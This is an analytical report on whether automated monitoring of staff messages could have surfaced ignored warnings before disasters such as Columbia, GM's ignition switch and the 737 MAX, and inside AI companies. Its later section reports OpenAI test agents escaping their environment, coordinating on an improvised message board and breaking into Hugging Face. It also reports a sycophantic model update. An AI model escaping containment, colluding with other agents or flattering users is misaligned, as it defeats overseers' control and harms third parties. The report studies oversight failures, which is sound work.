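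The engineers took this as a refusal of their own request, although Ham was partly reacting to calls Hale and Austin had made. A contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", and most of the engineers had no idea what that meant. They had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

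Rocha then drafted an email in which he called the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", warned of "potentially grave hazards", and cited the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague from Mission Control offered to pursue the pictures through her own managers. Rocha declined because he thought the answer would be the same. She still raised it with a flight director, who checked and emailed back that he considered it "a dead issue".

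Monitoring software would have had one very good chance to catch the warning, when Rocha emailed Shack at 4:41 p.m. on 21 January. He asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help, and said that without better images the team's answers might range from acceptable to horrible. If a monitor had forwarded the email to Ham that evening, she would have known the next morning who wanted the images and why. NASA slides on the episode describe how the requests took different paths and managers shut all of them down. A program could not have put all three together, because only Rocha's was in writing; Page and White had made theirs aloud. Rocha also drafted an email that he didn't send. To catch it, NASA would have had to monitor what its engineers typed and decided not to send, which is much more intrusive than reading their email.

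The alert might also have come too late. After the accident, NASA worked out for the Board how another shuttle, Atlantis, could have rescued the crew. Managers would have asked for pictures on the third day of the flight, and astronauts would have inspected the wing on the fifth. The crew would then have conserved supplies until Atlantis arrived in mid-February. The Board thought a rescue was conceivable if managers had established before the seventh day, 22 January, that the damage was catastrophic. Rocha sent his request late on the sixth. Astronauts might still have tried to patch the wing, but NASA rated that option high risk. Page's request and the emailed film clip both came early enough, but Page made his request face to face, and hundreds of people already had the clip.

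Later messages would have been harder for a program to interpret than what Rocha had written earlier. On 24 January so many engineers came to the briefing on the team's results that they lined the hallway. The team had used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of debris 400 times larger than the standard one in the program's database, and they stressed how uncertain the estimate was. An hour later Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, summarised the results aloud for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked whether there was a safety problem, he said there was not. The official minutes of the meeting left out the foam strike. On 26 January Rocha complained by email that Ham had come away thinking the analysis was finished. The same email concluded that there was no safety issue, so a monitor that flagged it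 would have passed on that reassurance about the wing along with the complaint.

Some written worries did survive. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, simulated a landing with two flat tyres. He shared his most unfavourable scenario only with his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson, while a wider group received the favourable results. On 28 January he emailed a colleague to ask whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best". None of this reached Ham's team. A monitor could easily have passed on the unfavourable scenario, but Daugherty was worried about the landing, and Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, long before it could land. All seven people aboard died.

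Ham and her colleagues also knew of the danger. On 22 January she asked Austin whether NASA could rule out dangerous damage from any foam loss, given how light foam is. He answered "NO" and listed the wing's reinforced carbon panels among the most critical areas. The day before, she had told a meeting that the strike was "not really a factor during the flight" because little could be done about it. She also relied on a tile specialist who expected a repair job after landing and who, according to the Board, was not an expert on the carbon panels. NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for pictures and deferred to the shuttle managers. The engineers' request got lost and the managers discounted the danger, and an alert could have fixed only the first problem.

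### General Motors: everyone had a different piece

For a decade, people in different departments at General Motors (GM) knew different things about the same ignition switch, whereas the engineers who worried about Columbia all knew about the same foam strike. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine, disabled the power steering and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014. At the time, it linked the defect to at least 13 deaths, and its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

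GM hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why this took so long. His 325-page report and the lawsuits that preceded it show roughly who had what:

| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| The switch's design engineer | He approved the switch in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. In 2006 he approved a stiffer one without changing the part number. |
| Engineers handling complaints | From 2004 they knew that cars stalled when drivers knocked the key. They treated this as an inconvenience, and most did not realise that it also disabled the airbags. |
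| A Wisconsin state trooper | In 2007 he concluded that the position of the key had probably kept the airbags from inflating in a crash that killed two teenagers. GM had a copy of his report that year. |
| Lawyers | They saw a series of claims about airbags that had failed to inflate, and received warnings that juries might award punitive damages. |
| GM's safety investigators | They could not explain why the failures stopped with newer cars, because the part number implied that the switches were identical. |

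In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt compared an old switch with a newer one and found that they differed. GM's own product safety team had at one point tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

GM is the strongest case for monitoring in this section and the last. Almost all the information was in writing, and GM had years to put it together. In 2007, a program that could read both the complaint files and the legal files might have matched the trooper's conclusion with the stalling reports. This would have required little knowledge of cars, because the trooper had already explained the connection.

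GM had also tried to solve this problem with people. One of its review committees included engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would recognise when a fault in one system affected another, according to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014). *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes his remark that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees". He still could not determine who had made the decisions. Even a monitor that assembled the evidence perfectly could have had nobody to send it to, unless GM had named a recipient with the power to order a recall.

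Software would have had trouble using some of the evidence. Records of the airbag failures were building up in the legal files, and companies restrict access to their lawyers' correspondence because sharing it widely can lose them the right to keep it out of court. A program that matched documents by part number would have made the same mistake as the safety investigators. Valukas's team knew which defect it was looking for and still went through more than 41 million documents and held over 350 interviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. A monitor in 2007 would have had to pick out the switch from every other part that customers were complaining about.

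Claims data could also have revealed the problem. *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, from the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that thought the report too kind to GM, objects that Valukas ignored 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models. GM had reported these claims to the federal regulator through 2013. Many of them presumably had nothing to do with the switch, but an unusual rate of airbag failures might have shown up in them earlier than in anyone's email.

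GM's staff also discounted part of the warning. The engineers who handled complaints and their managers knew about the stalling but decided that a fix was not worth the cost. The lawyers did not heed warnings about punitive damages. But Valukas found that Mary Barra, the chief executive, and other top executives did not know about the switch until December 2013. In MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), one victim's mother said she still questioned this. If Valukas is right, top executives would have learned something new from an alert at any time in the previous decade.

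### The 737 MAX: alarming messages, some about the wrong thing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes this as contrary to a regulatory requirement and to long-standing engineering principles.

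Investigators later found several concerns that Boeing staff had recorded before the first crash. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In December 2015 an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, told another pilot in a chat that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 programme to recommend stopping the production line. He wrote that workers were exhausted and that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft.

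A monitor would have treated these messages very differently from one another. The engineer's question about the sensor was the most important but also the most ordinary. Aircraft designers routinely ask each other such questions, and Boeing's engineers considered this one and kept the design. A monitor would have had little reason to rank it above thousands of others.

Almost any monitor would have flagged Forkner's chat. He had just learned that MCAS now worked at much lower speeds than he had thought. His job included dealing with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about pilot training, and he had already asked it to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. One part of Boeing had expanded the system, and the person describing the aircraft to the regulator had not known. An alert in 2016 could have brought those two facts together, probably with less effort than any other remedy in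 this case. Boeing did not give the chat to the Justice Department until early 2019, or to the FAA until that October.

The chat was also ambiguous. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that he had been describing a fault in the simulator. If someone had received an alert about the chat in 2016 and called him, he might have given the same explanation, and they might have closed the alert.

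Pierson's email went to someone with the authority to act, who met him and kept the line running. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. An automated alert could have reached the board sooner. But people still dispute whether factory conditions played any part in the crashes, and his email would have drawn the board's attention to tired workers and late parts, not to MCAS. Other staff had written in chats that they would not want their families on a MAX because of how airlines would train its pilots. A program that searched for expressions of fear would have found many, mostly about problems other than MCAS.

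One warning clearly did not reach senior leaders in time. In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. They decided to fix it in a later software update. Boeing said afterwards that its senior leaders did not learn of the problem until after the first crash.

Across the programme as a whole, however, the main failure was that people discounted the warnings they had. According to the trade publication AirInsight (2020), the House committee concluded that Boeing inadequately addressed or simply dismissed its own staff's concerns about MCAS. In its overall verdict, the committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency from management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen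 Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Software that reported to Boeing's managers would not have helped much with the lack of transparency, because those managers would have decided what to tell the regulator. The FAA also discounted a warning from its own analysts, who estimated in December 2018 that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

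### Washington: the warning was in the radar data

On 29 January 2025 a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The FAA had laid out a helicopter route that passed directly under the jets' approach path, and no procedure kept the two kinds of traffic apart.

In a preliminary report in March 2025, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. That is about thirteen a day, or 1.6% of the roughly 944,000 airline arrivals and departures. On 85 of those occasions, about two a month, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

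A program that reads messages would have missed all of this, because it was in flight-tracking data and someone had to count to find it. *Flirting with Disaster*, a policy essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a railway equivalent. The industry automatically records each time a train passes a red signal, and any rise in the total means the line has become less safe. Staff reports are harder to interpret, since a rise may only mean that people are paying more attention. The FAA could have had the same kind of measure at Reagan National with a fairly simple query.

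The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. It also concludes that the FAA did not act on recommendations from local air traffic controllers and helicopter operators who had raised concerns about known trouble spots. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* likewise describes weaknesses that were visible in safety data long before the accident.

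The FAA had both the controllers' concerns and the tracking data, but nobody seems to have presented them together to someone who could move the route. Officials can easily put off a local tower's recommendation when it reads like a preference, but it would have been much harder to put off if it had included the figure "85 times in 39 months". A monitor that could read the controllers' messages and query the tracking data might have added that figure to the warning. With access only to the messages, it would have forwarded a request that officials had already declined to act on.

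The Army, by contrast, had no programme for monitoring flight data from helicopters near major airports, and it took little part in safety reporting systems. Its safety staff did not know that crews routinely flew above the route's maximum altitude. An automated monitor would have had no message to find and no data set to query, and a monitor at the FAA could not have read the Army's mail anyway.

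In an older case, analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. A single airline might have treated each report as an isolated event, but the analysts could see a pattern because they had reports from the whole country. The reporting system, like the proposed monitor, could only advise. Its findings did not reach the right decision-makers at the FAA, which took no corrective action until several accidents had happened (Tamuz, 2004, in *Understanding Accident Precursors*).

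### Structural secrecy

In these cases, the people who needed to know about a danger often did not know about it, or did not know how bad it was, even though hardly anyone had set out to hide it from them. Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the ordinary way an organisation divides its work and reports on it unintentionally conceals how serious a problem is. She developed the idea to explain the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission had suggested that middle managers suppressed information, but Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, points out that everyone involved knew the O-rings were being damaged. The reason to worry about the damage was lost as information passed up the hierarchy.

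Division of labour is part of the reason warnings are not passed on or put together. When each group is responsible for one piece of a system, it learns that piece well and has to trust other groups about the rest. GM's complaint engineers could judge a stall, but another group was responsible for the airbags. Outside safety regulators at NASA had the same difficulty. They visited only occasionally, so they relied on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious, and the engineers did not tell them about problems they considered settled.

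Warnings can also be lost when evidence is summarized for senior reviewers. Before each shuttle launch, engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the time the same material reached the top review, it was two pages long and took ten minutes to present. The ambiguous and contradictory evidence was gone, because people cut such evidence when they have to be brief and agree on a conclusion. Much the same happened within a single morning to the analysis of the foam strike on Columbia. People in a crowded room heard about a method used far beyond its limits, but the mission managers were given only a short spoken summary with one remark about uncertainty, and anyone who relied on the minutes learned nothing about the problem.

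The words people use can also hide a danger. Vaughan found that NASA used "catastrophe" as an official category for ranking what would happen if a part failed, and that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. When engineers were really worried, they tended to say that they would have "a bad day" if something went wrong. Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, the tile specialist whom Columbia's managers trusted used the same phrase in an email to mean the loss of the shuttle and its crew, while explaining why he expected to replace only a few tiles.

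Software would have been less certain to catch Roger Boisjoly's memo about the O-rings than it seems, because routine paperwork also used the word "catastrophe." Boisjoly clearly meant it as more than a routine category, since he also asked his company for a dedicated team. But a program that flagged the word would have flagged a great deal of that paperwork too, and one that had learned to ignore it might have missed his memo. The program would have had to distinguish routine uses of the word from the way people at NASA wrote when they were frightened.

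A monitor could still weaken structural secrecy in a way that another committee could not, because it can show senior managers an engineer's own words without intermediate summaries. Ham could have read Rocha's sentence about answers that ranged from acceptable to horrible, instead of hearing that there was no issue. But an alert is also a summary. If the head of safety gets forty alerts a week, somebody will soon ask for a one-page digest, and the digest will leave out the same things that NASA's ten-minute reviews left out. An alert is more likely to preserve this information if it includes the original passage and the names of people who disagree with it.

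### The accidents together

The table sorts the accidents in this section and the last by how the warning failed.

| Accident | Main failure | Also present | Evidence outside staff messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Discounted by Thiokol and Marshall | Not passed on to the officials who launched | Engineers' objections, spoken while the line was muted |
| Boeing 757 turbulence, early 1990s | Not passed on to the right FAA officials | | Pilots' reports to an outside programme |
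| Columbia, 2003 | Not passed on: the request for pictures | Discounted: the danger from foam | Two spoken requests and an unsent draft |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Discounted by TEPCO | Not passed on to the regulator until days before | |
| GM ignition switch, recall in 2014 | Unconnected across departments | Discounted by engineers and lawyers; not passed on to top executives | Injury and death claims |
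| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Discounted within the programme and by the FAA | Unconnected: the design change and the training advice; not passed on to senior leaders | A simulator test |
| Titan, 2023 | Discounted by the chief executive | Unnoticed: the change in the strain readings | Hull sensor data |
| Washington collision, 2025 | Unconnected: tracking data and controllers' concerns | Discounted by the FAA; unnoticed by the Army | Flight-tracking data |

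Discounting is the main failure in four of the eight cases, but that number means very little because the cases were chosen to illustrate different failures. The column beside it is more informative. The four main accidents in this section were chosen because they looked like cases of lost or scattered warnings, which made discounting less likely to appear, yet people with some authority had discounted part of the warning in every one. This is a reason to doubt that a company could prevent many accidents just by passing information upwards, although in six of the eight cases someone higher up or at a regulator would have learned something new.

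Investigations probably make it seem more common than it is for people to discount a warning. Investigators have legal powers, and the public wants to know who was responsible, so they search hardest for someone who knew of the danger. Warnings that nobody recognised leave fewer traces. None of the eight cases mainly involves an unnoticed warning, but such accidents certainly happen. On five flights before the Concorde crash of 2000, for example, tyres had burst and punctured the fuel tanks. Issues in Science and Technology includes this among signals that people saw without understanding the threat.

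All eight cases also ended badly, so the table cannot show how often a warning gets through and somebody fixes the problem. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how the staff of the Columbia investigation also studied technical problems from the same years for which NASA had halted launches, under the same budget and schedule pressure. This is the right kind of comparison because it can reveal what was different about the warnings that worked, but it covers only one agency.

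Systematically coding many inquiry reports would be more useful than any hand-picked list. Turner's study of 84 British inquiries comes closest among the works discussed here, but it has little on warnings that everybody recognised, and Choo relies on a few chosen disasters. A better study would take every major inquiry that a body such as the NTSB published over a fixed period and record who had each warning, when, and whether it was in writing. Two people would code each report separately, so that the results do not depend on one reader's hindsight. The study would also need projects in which someone raised a similar warning and no accident followed, which are much harder to find because successful projects do not lead to inquiries.

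## What happened to warnings inside AI companies

AI companies have a much shorter record than NASA or the car industry, and no outside investigator has examined their files the way the NTSB examines a crash. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evidence on other cases comes from short accounts by the companies and from reporters who saw messages or spoke to unnamed employees.

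The four questions for judging past accidents apply here too. In most of these cases, people with authority already had the warning. The Hugging Face incident is the main exception and the only case for which a company has published a day-by-day reconstruction.

### Hugging Face: what staff knew, and when

An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing agents' abilities on a set of hacking problems, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them traded messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

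In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Most of it is about the agents, but it also shows what the staff saw:

- Around 26 May: An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
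- 5 July: Another alert went off after the agents had overloaded the software service that hosted the board. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- 11 to 13 July: The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 19 July: A third alert led staff to stop the test. The next day they found evidence that their own agents were behind the break-in.

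The first sighting came about six and a half weeks before the break-in, the June alert two weeks before, and the July alert six days before. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating with one another. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it only eight days earlier. The company had this information, but it had not reached the people deciding what to do. Without it, they repaired the compromised service. If they had known that the agents were cooperating, they might have expected the agents to look for another way out together. The agents found one within two days of the repaired service coming back.

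Automated monitoring would have been easier here than in most of the accidents described above. The staff who wrote about these events probably used the same unusual words, such as the name of the service and "message board". A program that read the 5 July incident ticket and searched for earlier mentions could have found the June investigation immediately, as well as the May team's messages, if there were any. This takes much less judgement than picking one warning out of thousands of messages, because the program can take its search terms from the incident ticket.

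There are two reasons for caution. First, OpenAI does not say whom the May team told, or whether anyone on the team wrote anything down. Second, the on-call staff already had the essential facts on 27 June and let the run continue, so a leader with those facts might have done the same. OpenAI's report does not explain the staff's decision. One plausible reason is that signs of hacking are expected in a test of hacking ability.

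Familiarity may have been another factor. A letter to OpenAI from the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* magazine that, internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". That sounds a lot like Vaughan's normalization of deviance. If staff often wrote about agents getting around their restrictions, a monitor with a sensible limit on false alarms might also have ranked the May sighting as routine.

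Part of OpenAI's explanation is that such behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", which is close to Hopkins's fourth reason for missed warnings. The company has since begun writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

An alert on 6 July would have had a real chance of delaying the restart. The responders had just taken down a service that researchers relied on, and waiting a few more days would have done little harm. But given the decision on 27 June, the chance was probably not much better than even.

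OpenAI did not immediately connect the break-in to its own agents, even after Hugging Face announced it publicly on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. A monitor that read only OpenAI's messages would have missed the evidence held by Hugging Face.

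Monitoring the agents themselves would have been a more direct remedy. OpenAI says its current system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, once it knew what to look for. The May sighting came much earlier, six and a half weeks before the break-in, but an alert that quotes an agent's plan is much harder to dismiss than a colleague's remark that something odd happened.

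### The emails to executives

In late September, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper's reporters saw the messages.

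The emails' contents are fairly well established because the emails are documents, but what happened next is less certain. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards in response comes from the employees, whom the newspaper does not name. A longer account by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构*, adds that staff had raised such concerns for months and felt that the company ignored them or acted too slowly. In that account, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, did not dispute the emails' contents. He said that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for them, but acknowledged that it needed to improve its practices faster.

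This warning was discounted. It was in writing, so any monitor would have flagged it, but the alert would have gone to executives who had already responded to the warning. The alert would have reached someone new only if it had bypassed them and gone, for instance, to the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

The executives have a partial defence. The employees were complaining about a general weakness rather than reporting a particular danger, and somebody at a company like OpenAI probably makes a similar complaint before most releases. Nobody outside the company knows how many such emails the executives received, or how many of the tests went fine.

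But OpenAI could have acted on the warning without stopping anything. It already monitored the reasoning of its staff's coding agents, and after the break-in it extended this monitoring to the tests. The employees had apparently asked for something close to the measure that OpenAI now believes would have caught the attack. TEPCO was in a similar position with its watertight doors.

OpenAI did act on at least one warning. On 28 September, the day before the story about the emails, it announced that it would not release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网. Few such cases are on record, and this one shows that staff could stop a release. But it came two months after a very public failure, during a company-wide review, when overruling the researchers would have been much more embarrassing.

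### Years of complaints about security

Staff had also worried about how well OpenAI protected its secrets. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reports that employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

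Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared repository, so staff could see technical details of projects that were not theirs. Research documents also circulated widely on GitHub and Slack. Three of the sources said that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through a security review. OpenAI disputes the overall account, saying that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and now reviews the testing tools periodically.

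In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, was among those who thought the company's security was too weak.

If the five sources are right, staff had already warned the board as well as the managers, so an alert to the board would have repeated that warning. Enron's directors were in much the same position.

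The evidence of harm is weaker. Reuters published its story after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive meeting room. Several former employees said they were not surprised, but hindsight bias would make them say that whether or not they had expected it. Prosecutors charged a man, then an OpenAI engineer, with planting the device, but nobody has shown that the weaknesses staff complained about made it possible. The interviews also don't establish that OpenAI left every complaint unanswered. In August 2026, Reuters' sources said, the executive in charge of a new security effort moved a quarter of the production engineers to work on infrastructure.

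Outsiders also had trouble getting warnings through. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems that could have let them read staff Slack messages. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, first disparaged the lengths they had gone to, according to 凤凰网, and later apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September another group reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. The report sat in OpenAI's official reporting programme until one of the group, Patrick Wardle, wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded promptly.

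Hacktron's warning was discounted at first. Wardle's was not initially passed on to the people with authority, who acted as soon as they received it. Software that ranked incoming reports by severity might well have helped Wardle, without anyone reading staff messages.

### Tumbler Ridge: an alert about a customer

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, described scenes of gun violence to the chatbot. An automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed what to do. Some thought the user might commit real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*.

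On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, allegedly killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide.

This case is evidence only about what people do once software has found something and colleagues have taken it seriously. Because the messages were from a customer to a chatbot, the case doesn't show whether software can find warnings in what staff write to each other, or how staff would react to a program reading their messages.

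OpenAI said the conversations did not meet its standard for telling the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came about eight months later. Few people would call an attack eight months away imminent, so staff who applied the rule correctly could have declined to report the user even if they had been certain of the danger. The warning was discounted in large part because of a rule written in advance.

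There are good reasons for a strict rule, since many people write about violence without intending any and a police visit can do them real harm. To tell whether this user stood out in June 2025, outsiders would need to know how many other users OpenAI's staff had debated in the same way, and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. Without those numbers, the case has the same problem as the five investigated launches in the earlier example.

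Accounts also differ on who made the decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, relies on the same *Journal* investigation but writes that the dozen employees themselves decided not to report the user. If so, the warning may never have reached senior managers. OpenAI admits only that it did not alert the authorities. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town's residents that he was "deeply sorry" for this. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but grossly insufficient, and has argued for a single national threshold for such reports.

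### Testers who thought a model felt off

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and soon published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

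The people who approved the launch had the testers' comments, so this too was a discounted warning. But it was vague, because the testers were mostly uneasy about tone and style and had not named sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks also included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. Boisjoly had the same difficulty confirming his concern about the cold O-rings. The trial with users was misleading, because a model that flatters people is likely to do well when you ask them whether they like it.

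A monitor that looked for alarming language would probably have missed a remark that something felt off. A program that collected the testers' comments and counted how many had independently said much the same thing might have been more useful, since it would have given the launch team a number to weigh against the favourable ones. In response, OpenAI said it would now treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the other measurements looked good.

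### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Most of this record concerns OpenAI, partly because its incident was the largest and reporters have investigated it most closely. Warnings at other companies have also become public, mostly through the press.

The best example is at Google. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that an employee had posted a note about Google's chatbot, Bard, in an internal message group that February. It read, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw it. In March, the head of Google's AI governance team overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had found that Bard was not ready. She told Bloomberg that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and sent it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

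A monitor could not have helped surface a message that already had 7,000 readers. But the Bard launch also did not end in disaster, so it is the kind of comparison case that accident reports leave out. Staff gave an emphatic written warning, leaders overrode it, and the result was an unreliable chatbot that Google went on improving. A monitor set to stop launches over messages like this one would have stopped Bard, and it is not obvious that this would have been worth it.

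*The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta staff in several departments had raised concerns about chatbots that would engage in sexual role-play, including with minors. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts, even after a user claimed to be 13. Meta called the newspaper's tests of the chatbots manipulative and unrepresentative, but it changed its products after seeing the findings. In January 2026, an unnamed source told CNN that xAI staff had repeatedly raised concerns, including with Elon Musk, about inappropriate content from the company's chatbot, Grok.

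In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios mentions no earlier warnings from staff at either company, though there may have been some that have not become public.

### Why the known cases lean towards ignored warnings

| Warning | Who had it | How it failed | What the account rests on |
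|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' message board, late May 2026 | An internal team at OpenAI | Unconnected with the later alerts; apparently not passed on | OpenAI's report |
| Alert of 27 June 2026 | OpenAI's on-call staff | Discounted, then not passed on to incident leaders | OpenAI's report |
| Emails about monitoring of tests | OpenAI's top executives | Discounted | Emails that reporters saw; unnamed staff on what followed |
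| Complaints about security, from before late 2022 | OpenAI's leaders and board | Discounted, at least in part | Five unnamed people; OpenAI disputes the picture |
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | About a dozen staff and, by one account, senior managers | Discounted under a fixed threshold | Press reports; OpenAI's statement and apology |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The people who approved the launch | Discounted | OpenAI's account |
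| Bard, early 2023 | Thousands of staff, and senior leaders | Discounted | Messages that reporters saw; Google's reply |
| Meta's chatbots, by April 2025 | Unclear | Discounted or not passed on | An internal note and unnamed staff |

By a simple count, the usual failure is discounting. People with authority usually had the warning, which contradicts the second premise of the argument for monitoring. This is probably right for the public cases, but the way they became public makes the count unreliable. An employee who emailed executives and was brushed off has a document and a grievance, and is therefore more likely to talk to a reporter than an engineer who mentioned something odd in a small channel and then forgot about it. Warnings that never reached anyone with authority are the least likely to appear in a newspaper, but they are also the ones a monitor would help with most.

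The Hugging Face case supports this suspicion. It is the only case in the table in which a company used its records to reconstruct events day by day, and the reconstruction revealed a warning that one group of staff had and another group needed. Similar reconstructions of the other cases might reveal more such warnings, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how many.

Companies may also have incidents that staff know about but nobody discloses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely paralleled the run-up to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. It is unclear whether any of them knew before July. If they did, the wiki incident was also a good warning.

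### How little outsiders can check

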